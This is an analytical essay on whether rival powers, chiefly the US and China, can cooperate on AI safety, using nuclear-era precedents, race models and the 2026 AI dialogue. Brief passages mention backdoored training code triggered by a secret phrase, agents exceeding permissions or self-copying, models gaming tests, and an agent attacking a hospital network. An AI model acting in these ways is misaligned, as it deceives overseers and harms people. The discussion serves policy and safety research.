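During the nuclear test ban negotiations, a proposal by American and Soviet scientists reached both heads of government within three months. The two governments disagreed about inspections because distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes". In December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of them, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, and it did not use the stations.

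Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. American scientists had argued that such defences would make the other side build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, found this argument strange and defended missile defence to President Johnson in 1967. Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument at Pugwash and related meetings since about 1964, and some of them advised the leadership. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of these contacts, concludes that they helped to change Soviet policy. But the United States had started building its own defences by then, so Moscow had reason to want a limit anyway. Pugwash probably made the treaty easier to reach, but nobody can show that the treaty depended on it.

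### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an allied army might otherwise have been able to use them. His administration wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as deadly as one that Khrushchev ordered.

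In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American approach to coded locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The government also shared basic information about the locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A Soviet engineer who learned about them could design one for a Soviet weapon without knowing the American codes.

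The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons. Its leaders worried about losing control of them, which gave them a strong reason to fit locks even without American advice, so it is uncertain how much the disclosure influenced them. Still, the Americans gave up very little by sharing the information, and the two sides did not need to trust each other.

### Work inside the weapons laboratories

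When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia inherited hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet state had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the police to protect this material. Many sites had no accurate inventory, so a poorly paid employee might have taken a small amount without anyone noticing.

In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. The laboratories began with basic science, including joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, because neither side had to reveal weapon designs. Work on protecting nuclear material started in 1994. American specialists demonstrated radiation detectors for doorways and computer systems for tracking material, and Russian engineers adapted them and installed them at their own sites. An official programme had made slow progress because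 Russia did not want American contractors inside sensitive buildings. Scientists who had already worked together for two years found it easier to agree on what visitors could see.

Nobody can count the thefts that these improvements prevented, but Russian staff ran the new systems themselves, which is good evidence that the laboratories transferred the skills. The cooperation lasted about twenty years, but personal trust between scientists could not protect it from a break between their governments, and most of it ended in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

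### Ding's comparison of four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared these episodes with two less successful ones. He wanted to explain why the United States helped some nuclear rivals secure their weapons and withheld help from others, even though better security would have benefited it in every case.

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between scientists | Outcome |
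|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Early locks | Limited | The United States shared the basic idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex security systems | Close, through the laboratories | It shared know-how |
| China, 1990s | Advanced locks | Recent and limited | It did not share the locks |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Advanced locks | Very limited | It gave other equipment and training but withheld the locks |

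Ding argues that more complex technologies require more contact to transfer. The recipient can develop a simple safety device after hearing the concept. Advanced locks sit deep inside a weapon to stop a thief from bypassing them, so an engineer explaining how to fit one may have to discuss how the weapon works. The recipient also has to reveal something about its own design. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. In such cases, scientists can share know-how only if they already know each other well enough to separate the useful details from the secret ones.

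The argument fits the evidence, but four cases cannot rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, while American relations with China had been bad since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Soviet case is the best evidence that friendship was not essential, because the Americans described their locks only weeks after a crisis that nearly led to nuclear war. Ding's finding therefore seems most reliable for simple ideas, which a state can give to a real enemy. It is less clear whether close ties between scientists would be enough to transfer complex know-how between hostile states.

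### Dialogues, reports and panels on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the nearest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences for AI. They bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The IDAIS website lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

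IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), produced at the Venice meeting, proposed an international body through which states would agree on minimum precautions, such as registering advanced models. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without permission. The scientists also asked for independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Pugwash used to produce similar concepts, and these involve no secret information. But the money would have to come from governments, companies and philanthropists who were not bound by the statement.

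Singapore brought together a larger group to decide what safety researchers should work on. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus of 2025. An updated edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes sections on the risk of losing control of AI systems and on secure infrastructure for testing them. A list of research priorities is easier to agree on than a red line because it does not require anyone to stop doing anything. It still helps laboratories avoid duplicating foreign work and helps standards committees see which methods are not ready.

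The International AI Safety Report collects published evidence instead of making recommendations. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel, and over 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An interim version in 2024 involved both the United States and China. Such a report lets officials in rival states start from the same description of the evidence, even if they distrust each other's advisers.

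The UN has set up a more permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Minkara, its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and will report every year. They include people from the United States, Russia, Iran and Israel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel can therefore tell governments that a test is unreliable, but not that they should ban the models that failed it.

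These efforts are less independent than they appear. Bengio attended the Venice meeting, chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and is one of Bucknall's co-authors. This overlap helps ideas move quickly between groups, but it also makes agreement between two of these documents weaker evidence than if unconnected people had written them.

It is too early to say what these reports have changed, but a quieter dialogue has plausibly influenced governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that these talks helped lay the groundwork for the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to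 use nuclear weapons. This agreement falls within the subject of the talks, but officials could have reached it without the academics. The talks may have mattered more as practice, because by 2024 both countries had experts who knew which questions the other side would discuss. Those experts could be useful again in the new official dialogue that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

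### Joint testing by government institutes

Several governments have gone beyond reports and compared how they test AI models. They do so through a network of AI institutes and offices, which was founded in 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name, with more emphasis on measurement methods.

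The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second, from February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a tester working only in English would miss this.

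In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants. The main aim was to develop common ways of testing agents, so the results are more useful for showing where the institutes' methods differ than for assessing any one model.

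Small differences in method can produce opposite results. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 per cent of runs. An institute that runs the test 10 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no violation, while one that runs it 200 times has less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing none. The first may report that the agent is safe and the second that it is not. If the institutes belonged to rival states, each might suspect the other of lying.

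China and Russia are not members of the network, so its joint tests do not yet involve the rivals whose suspicions matter most for strategic stability. Allies can still work out the method first, since it is easier to find out why two results differ when neither side suspects the other of sabotage.

### Which subjects rivals could work on

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of rival states doing technical AI safety research together. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a state's rival more than the state itself, expose secrets unrelated to the research, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They assess these risks in four areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, including standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and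 software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises capability everywhere | Mostly low | Low if they record established methods | Possible, because tools have many uses | Mostly indirect |
| Helps the rival more | Low if it only confirms known facts | Low if both sides know the methods | Limited, because both sides have access | Serious if testers share ways to get a model's best performance |
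| Exposes other secrets | Possible during inspections | Low if they avoid sensitive subjects | Possible if it builds on national systems | High for cyberattacks and weapons |
| Allows harm | A hidden back door could fake compliance | Mostly political, if one side bends the text to its interests | Misuse and tampering | Possible if testers get special access |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier subjects, but they don't rule out the others. For inspections they draw on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. A data centre inspection could work similarly if the inspector's instrument measured only total computing power. To prevent hidden back doors, they suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it, the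 kind of scrutiny Dual EC needed.

The paper relies on careful reasoning and does not measure what has leaked from past projects. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work, so it can show that a subject is fairly safe to discuss but not that discussing it is worthwhile. Two of its authors, including Siddiqui, work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings. Their interest in cooperation does not make the criteria wrong, but a security agency might score some of the risks higher.

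### A shared test and a shared training method

The criteria give clear results when applied to a shared test of whether AI agents stay within their permissions. American and Chinese engineers would agree on the tasks, the tools an agent may use, the number of runs and the scoring rules. Each side would then test its own models on its own computers.

A joint test of whether AI agents respect their permissions would do little to make models more capable. Developers might train their models to pass it, but that would be a good outcome if the models learned to respect their permissions and not just to recognise the test. The test would give the rival little advantage if the engineers left out their best techniques for getting high performance from a model. It need not expose other secrets, because the agent can work in a fictional company's network instead of a copy of a real one. One side could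 hide malicious code in the test software, so both should be able to read all of it and run it on isolated machines. The engineers should also choose any random numbers together.

The subject of a test matters more to its risk than whether people call it "safety". The same protocol would become much riskier if it were used to measure how well agents can attack power stations, though the procedure might look almost identical. Realistic tasks would reveal what each side knows about real weaknesses, and a developer could use the scores to see whether its cyber weapon was improving.

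A shared method for making models more reliable does worse on the first criterion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful. The effect can be large for agents. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it completes a 50-step task 36 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61 per cent, whether the task is booking a journey or breaking into a network.

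The second criterion is harder to apply, because the gain depends on what each side lacks. A country with plenty of computing power but unreliable agents would gain more than one with reliable agents but little computing power. On the third criterion, engineers who develop the method together may have to discuss their training data and earlier failures, which companies guard closely. The risk under the fourth is that a partner could contribute code that makes a model reliable except when its input contains a secret phrase.

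Ding's finding suggests a compromise in which scientists publish the concept and the evidence that it works, and each side develops its own version, as the Soviet Union could with locks. Discussing a method that is already public gives away very little. Joint development would require more trust than the United States and China had in late 2026, unless the method improved little besides safety. Armies might also use more reliable systems sooner, which would affect stability in ways that these four criteria do not cover.

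### From joint work to a standard

If the institutes in the network agree on how to test agents' permissions, they can publish the procedure as good practice, as they have done for other parts of evaluation, but publication would not make it a standard. A national body, such as Singapore's, could propose the procedure to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, where it would go through the usual drafting and ballots.

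Joint testing before drafting should save time, because a committee can see which instructions different laboratories interpret the same way. The committee would have to revise "Run the test several times", for example, if one institute ran it 10 times and another 200. A written standard still cannot convey all the know-how, so laboratories would occasionally need to repeat the same test on the same model and compare results, as chemical laboratories do with identical samples.

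The weakness of this route is that Chinese engineers might first see the method in SC 42, after ten other governments had settled most of it. They could reasonably complain that they were being asked to approve a Western text. Singapore belongs to the network and also invites researchers from both sides to work on its consensus, so it could reduce this problem by publishing early drafts and asking Chinese laboratories to try them before the formal proposal.

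Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the institutes' test methods to develop alongside the work of NIST and CEN-CENELEC, and proposes that the network of institutes grow into an international agency that would check compliance. A standard would give inspectors something definite to check, but states would also have to let them in, and agreeing on a test does not commit states to that.

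Rival states could even develop some shared standards for protecting model weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common methods for outsiders to verify that a developer's security is adequate without seeing the weights. They compare this with nuclear inspections and with ISO's cryptographic standards, which countries developed together while keeping their own systems secret. The proposal is reasonable for well-known protections such as secure hardware, but it would be unwise to extend it to a list of the attacks that each side's defences cannot yet stop.

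### Leaks, spies and staged meetings

New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the growth of China's nuclear industry to its systematic acquisition of foreign technology. This precedent raises similar concerns about exchanges on AI. One difference is that sharing a rule for recording AI agents' identities, unlike sharing a reactor design, does not transfer capability. But Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing trained people who later worked for Chinese AI companies, and a list of approved subjects could not have stopped them from taking their general skills with them. Long-term joint work therefore risks transferring more capability than a two-day meeting, even if both concern safety.

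American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s, but stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead secrets. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the committee's evidence. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later programme, from 2014 to 2020, that covered less sensitive subjects, including protection against nuclear terrorism. Both countries wanted that protection, and experts could discuss it without revealing how their own warheads worked.

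*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who argue that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason to keep their best scientists at home. Neither side can promise to learn nothing from the talks, but they can agree in advance to limit the agenda to subjects that each is willing to let the other learn about.

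Critics also complain that governments use dialogue to look responsible while they carry on as before. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026 gives some support to this view. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level, and that its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. A joint statement is poor evidence that anything will change, because it requires little of those who sign it. A test that both sides have run, or a method that one side has adopted from the other, is much better evidence. By that measure, the institutes' network has achieved more than the IDAIS meetings, but only among governments that were already on good terms.

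Scientists may also be unable to speak for themselves. The Soviet government chose who went to Pugwash and expected them to report back. Chinese researchers face political limits, and American law also restricts contact. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that in 2026 American sanctions led NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to refuse papers from some Chinese scholars and bar them from reviewing. The China Association for Science and Technology, which has close links to the state, and several other Chinese organisations then shunned the conference. Researchers with no part in the dispute could lose contact as a result.

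Exchange can be useful even when a state controls its scientists. A Soviet scientist who reported everything to Moscow was a good channel for an argument that the Americans wanted Moscow to hear. But state control makes opinions less reliable, since a delegate who says that Chinese laboratories take a risk seriously may be repeating an instruction. Test results are less affected if the other side can rerun the test on the same model. American researchers could do that without Beijing's permission if the model's weights were public. For a secret model, they would need the verification methods that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, many of which were still at an early stage in 2025.

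## How standards and exchange affect stability between rival powers

A test that American and Chinese engineers can both rerun makes war less likely only if it changes what a government deploys, what it believes about its rival, or what it could gain by acting first. The table lists four ways standards and exchange might do this.

| Possible effect | What has to be true | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
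| Military AI has fewer accidents | Armed forces apply the standard, and a rival might mistake an accident for an attack | Armies field more systems or trust them too much |
| Rivals can check each other's claims | Both run the same test on the model that matters | A state offers one model for testing and hides another |
| Both sides bear the cost of safety | Neither can gain a lead by skipping precautions | One side cheats, or both use safer methods to go faster |
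| Model weights are harder to steal | The leading developer keeps its lead and uses the time to be careful | The rival fears what it can no longer see or sabotage |

### Whether safer military AI prevents accidents

Standards can require testing in unusual conditions. More testing of this kind might have revealed faults in two earlier military systems, neither of which used modern AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack after its satellites misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after their largely automatic systems misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles.

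How an AI error could lead to war is still mostly hypothetical. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios are lacking for how such an error could start or prolong a conflict. He also said that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Without concrete scenarios, standards committees have to guess which faults matter most.

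Better reliability can also make each remaining error more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis is one in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only 9 per cent, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. If a standard cuts false alarms to a tenth, that chance rises to 50 per cent.

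In Schelling's game, with *h* at 0.9, a government waits as long as the chance of an attack is below 10 per cent. So it would ignore an alarm from the worse system but strike after one from the better system, even though half of the better system's alarms are false. Petrov had good reason to doubt his system, because it was new and showed only five missiles, far too few for a real first strike. A standard for warning systems should therefore require confirmation from an independent sensor as well as a low rate of false alarms.

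Imbrie and Kania argued in 2019 that working with a rival on AI safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation, but may also make the rival's machine learning more reliable, allowing it to deploy military AI sooner and use it more effectively. They wanted governments to weigh both effects.

Which effect is larger depends on what the rival would have done without help. Suppose its drone misidentifies 5 targets in 100, and shared research reduces this to 1 in 100. An army that would have fielded the drone anyway now makes fewer mistakes, but one that accepts no more than 2 errors in 100 now fields a weapon it would otherwise have held back. The decision whether to share research therefore depends on how much countries care about reliability when they field weapons, which Imbrie and Kania did not try to establish.

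Helping a rival is easiest to justify for systems that it already operates and whose failure would endanger everyone, such as the controls on its nuclear weapons, and harder to justify for a new attack drone.

### How shared tests could build trust

Cihon thinks standards bodies give rivals a place to reconcile opposing views, and that a first agreement on definitions or measurements can lead to stronger ones. He cites nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer as examples. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed governments to research and cooperation on ozone, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on the chemicals that destroy it.

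Standards may also help laboratories be more open. Publishing an advanced model, or even reporting exactly what it can do, could be dangerous, but a laboratory that publicly commits to a particular standard reveals something about its practices without giving away the model. Cihon hopes that laboratories with no other contact could learn enough about one another from such commitments to be less suspicious.

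The ozone agreements had advantages that AI agreements lack. Governments could estimate factories' output of ozone-depleting chemicals, industry was developing substitutes, and no country expected the chemicals to give it a military advantage. How much rivals can learn from a public commitment to an AI standard depends on how well they can check compliance. Americans can rerun a Chinese laboratory's test on a public model, but they cannot use a matching result to assess a secret military version.

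Repeated accurate reports would still be useful, because a government that had often reported bad results honestly would be more believable in a crisis. Shared definitions can help even when governments don't trust each other. If Chinese officials tell their American counterparts that an agent acted "without authorisation", the Americans need to know whether the agent broke its operator's limits or an intruder took control of it. They would respond differently in each case, and the definition would be hard to settle during a crisis.

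### What the race models assume

Cihon acknowledges that standards make AI development more efficient and could therefore speed up a race in which developers neglect precautions. He argues that enforced safety standards, together with greater trust, can counteract this. Formal models help show when these measures work.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team hates losing, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team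 as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what the rival can expect to gain. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the rival. It therefore overtakes whenever

*s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader cannot choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without losing the race, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of hostility between the rivals. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Reducing hostility can therefore improve safety without any new technology.

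Adding a standard with a minimum safety level of 0.5 to this game changes the result a great deal if both sides comply. The figures below use a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1.

| Arrangement | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both keep to the minimum | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader keeps to it | Rival | Just under 0.2 | Just over 80% |

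If both sides comply, the rival cannot go below the minimum of 0.5, so the leader can exceed that minimum by its whole lead of 0.3 and still win. If only the leader complies, the rival overtakes it by taking greater risks than the leader would have taken without a standard, so in this model a standard that one side secretly ignores is worse than no standard.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks on average when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This complicates Cihon's argument, because joint tests can reveal how close the rivals are. Exchanges should therefore focus on how each side tests and controls its systems, and avoid ranking models by performance. The two can't be fully separated, since a good test of an agent's dangerous abilities also measures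 its useful ones.

The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety work always slows development, and that every team understands the danger. In practice, developers can share a market, and some safety methods also make a product more attractive to customers. The model is useful for seeing which conditions matter, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability of a disaster.

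*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, applies similar reasoning to states. The rivals in their model want a technology that could cause a serious accident, and each can move faster by accepting more risk. One may start ahead of the other, and each cares who gets the technology first. In such a race, a state that receives a better safety method can use it to lower its risk of an accident or to go faster at the same risk.

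Suppose each side has an annual accident risk of 4 per cent per unit of speed, and both move at a speed of 1. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 7.8 per cent. A shared standard that halves the risk per unit of speed to 2 per cent lowers that chance to 4 per cent. If both sides then double their speed, the chance returns to 7.8 per cent. If they increase their speed by only half, it rises to 5.9 per cent, so they keep about half of the improvement.

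Whether governments would double their speed depends on how much they value extra speed. If each doubling is worth the same to a government, and it weighs that value against its expected losses from accidents, then it does best to go exactly twice as fast when the risk is halved. A government that sees little use in extra speed would keep most of the safety gain.

The annual risk figure can also mislead if both sides are racing toward a fixed goal. At double the speed, they reach it in half the time, so they face the same annual risk as before for half as many years, and the total risk falls. That improvement disappears only if risk rises more steeply, for example with the square of speed. Armed forces have no such endpoint, because they keep operating the systems they have built.

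Evidence from road safety suggests that people do not always cancel out a gain in safety by taking more risks. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, and found no support for the theory that they made drivers more careless. But rival states, unlike most drivers, are competing with each other, so they may be more tempted to take extra risks.

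### How weight security affects deterrence

Theft of the leader's weights shortens its lead over its rivals. In Armstrong's model, at *e* = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without falling behind. If theft cuts the lead to 0.1, that limit also falls to 0.1. Protecting weights could therefore give the leader time to be careful, but a government that feels secure in its lead may use that time to build more weapons instead.

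Strong security can also hide progress. A laboratory that isolates its networks and lets fewer people near its models gives a foreign intelligence service less to see. The foreign government may then assume that the laboratory is further ahead than it is. In the late 1950s American officials, who could see little of the Soviet missile programme, feared that it was far ahead of their own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. A laboratory could reduce this kind of fear by letting inspectors measure how much computing power it uses, while still keeping its model weights secret.

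Some deterrence proposals depend on states being able to damage a rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want states to keep model weights away from terrorists, so their strategy needs AI projects to be secure against terrorists but vulnerable to rival states.

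If a laboratory's defences could stop even the most capable state's hackers, a frightened rival might have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. The period before those defences are ready could be the most dangerous. A government that expects an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging a project this year but only 20 per cent next year has a reason to act now. The American scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1960s had a similar worry.

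This is a reason to introduce strong security gradually and openly, but a poor reason to leave weights unprotected. A government cannot be sure that only rivals who want to stop a project, and not those who want to copy it, will exploit a weakness. Stealing weights and stopping a training run also require different methods, so a standard can make theft much harder and still leave a data centre vulnerable to sabotage. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows a thief but does not protect the data centre's electricity supply.

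Rival powers' clearest common interest is security against criminals and terrorists. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported in May that American and Chinese delegations planned a protocol on best practices for keeping non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates, would be a natural starting point for the protocol.

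### Military declarations and agreements on incidents

Civilian standards affect armed forces mostly through the commercial products that militaries buy. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and NATO's standards agreements depend on what each member puts into its contracts. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires many states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. A shared test method could make those checks more consistent, but governments seldom publish the results, so a rival would have little to compare.

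Governments have turned to political promises. The United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though neither China nor Russia has. The endorsing states promise to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspections. It also leaves each state to decide what counts as rigorous testing, though a technical standard could define this. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 endorsed a set of principles for military AI, and that the United States and China did not.

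Armed forces have used agreements on military incidents for decades, and these require less than agreements to disclose or reduce weapons. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and aircraft. Captains had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss violations. The agreement did not require either side to reveal a weapon's design or reduce its fleet.

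The United States and China have had a similar Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998 and added rules for encounters in the air and at sea in 2014. The 1998 agreement did not prevent a collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane in 2001. China also cancelled talks under it in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, so the channel closed when tensions were high.

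The talks later resumed. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that officers reviewed the encounter rules at meetings in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed extending this approach to autonomous systems. An uncrewed ship might, for example, send a signal that it has no crew, and its navy might announce how the ship will react when another vessel comes too close. A foreign captain would then be less likely to mistake an automatic turn for an attack. A standards body could specify the signal, because both navies gain if every ship can read it, but governments would have to set the rules for using force.

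### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI Dialogue Opens"), so economic officials rather than generals have led the work. By late November, the two governments had committed to some of its results much more firmly than others.

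| Subject | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments confirmed it in writing in September | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Testing practice | Bessent said on 10 November that he expected an exchange | Which methods the two sides would share |
| Human control of military decisions | Bessent described an understanding on 20 November | A written text, definitions and monitoring |

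The incident channel has the firmest basis. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", so the two governments described their agreement on a name differently.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. The analyst Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical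 staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission.

Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent disables a hospital network in Shanghai. The laboratory must notice and tell the US government, which must then decide whether the event is serious enough to report to China. If the laboratory takes two days and Chinese investigators trace the attack to an American address in two hours, the warning comes too late to prevent suspicion. Standards bodies could write common rules for identifying agents, keeping logs and rating the severity of incidents, which would shorten that delay.

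A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim that the attack was accidental, so such a message would not prove the claim. The message would be more convincing if it came before the victim complained and included logs that the victim could compare with its own. But those logs might reveal how the laboratory works, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

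Bessent was more tentative about testing. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. An exchange limited to established test methods would be fairly safe by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

The understanding on military decisions could matter more for stability, but it is much less definite. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the countries to ensure AI "remains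 under human control", which could refer to civilian chatbots as well as missiles.

Even the American version is ambiguous. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile would probably break the first rule but might be allowed under the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death") asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who approves hundreds of strikes a day may hardly look at them, just as people who supervise AI agents often approve requests without reading them.

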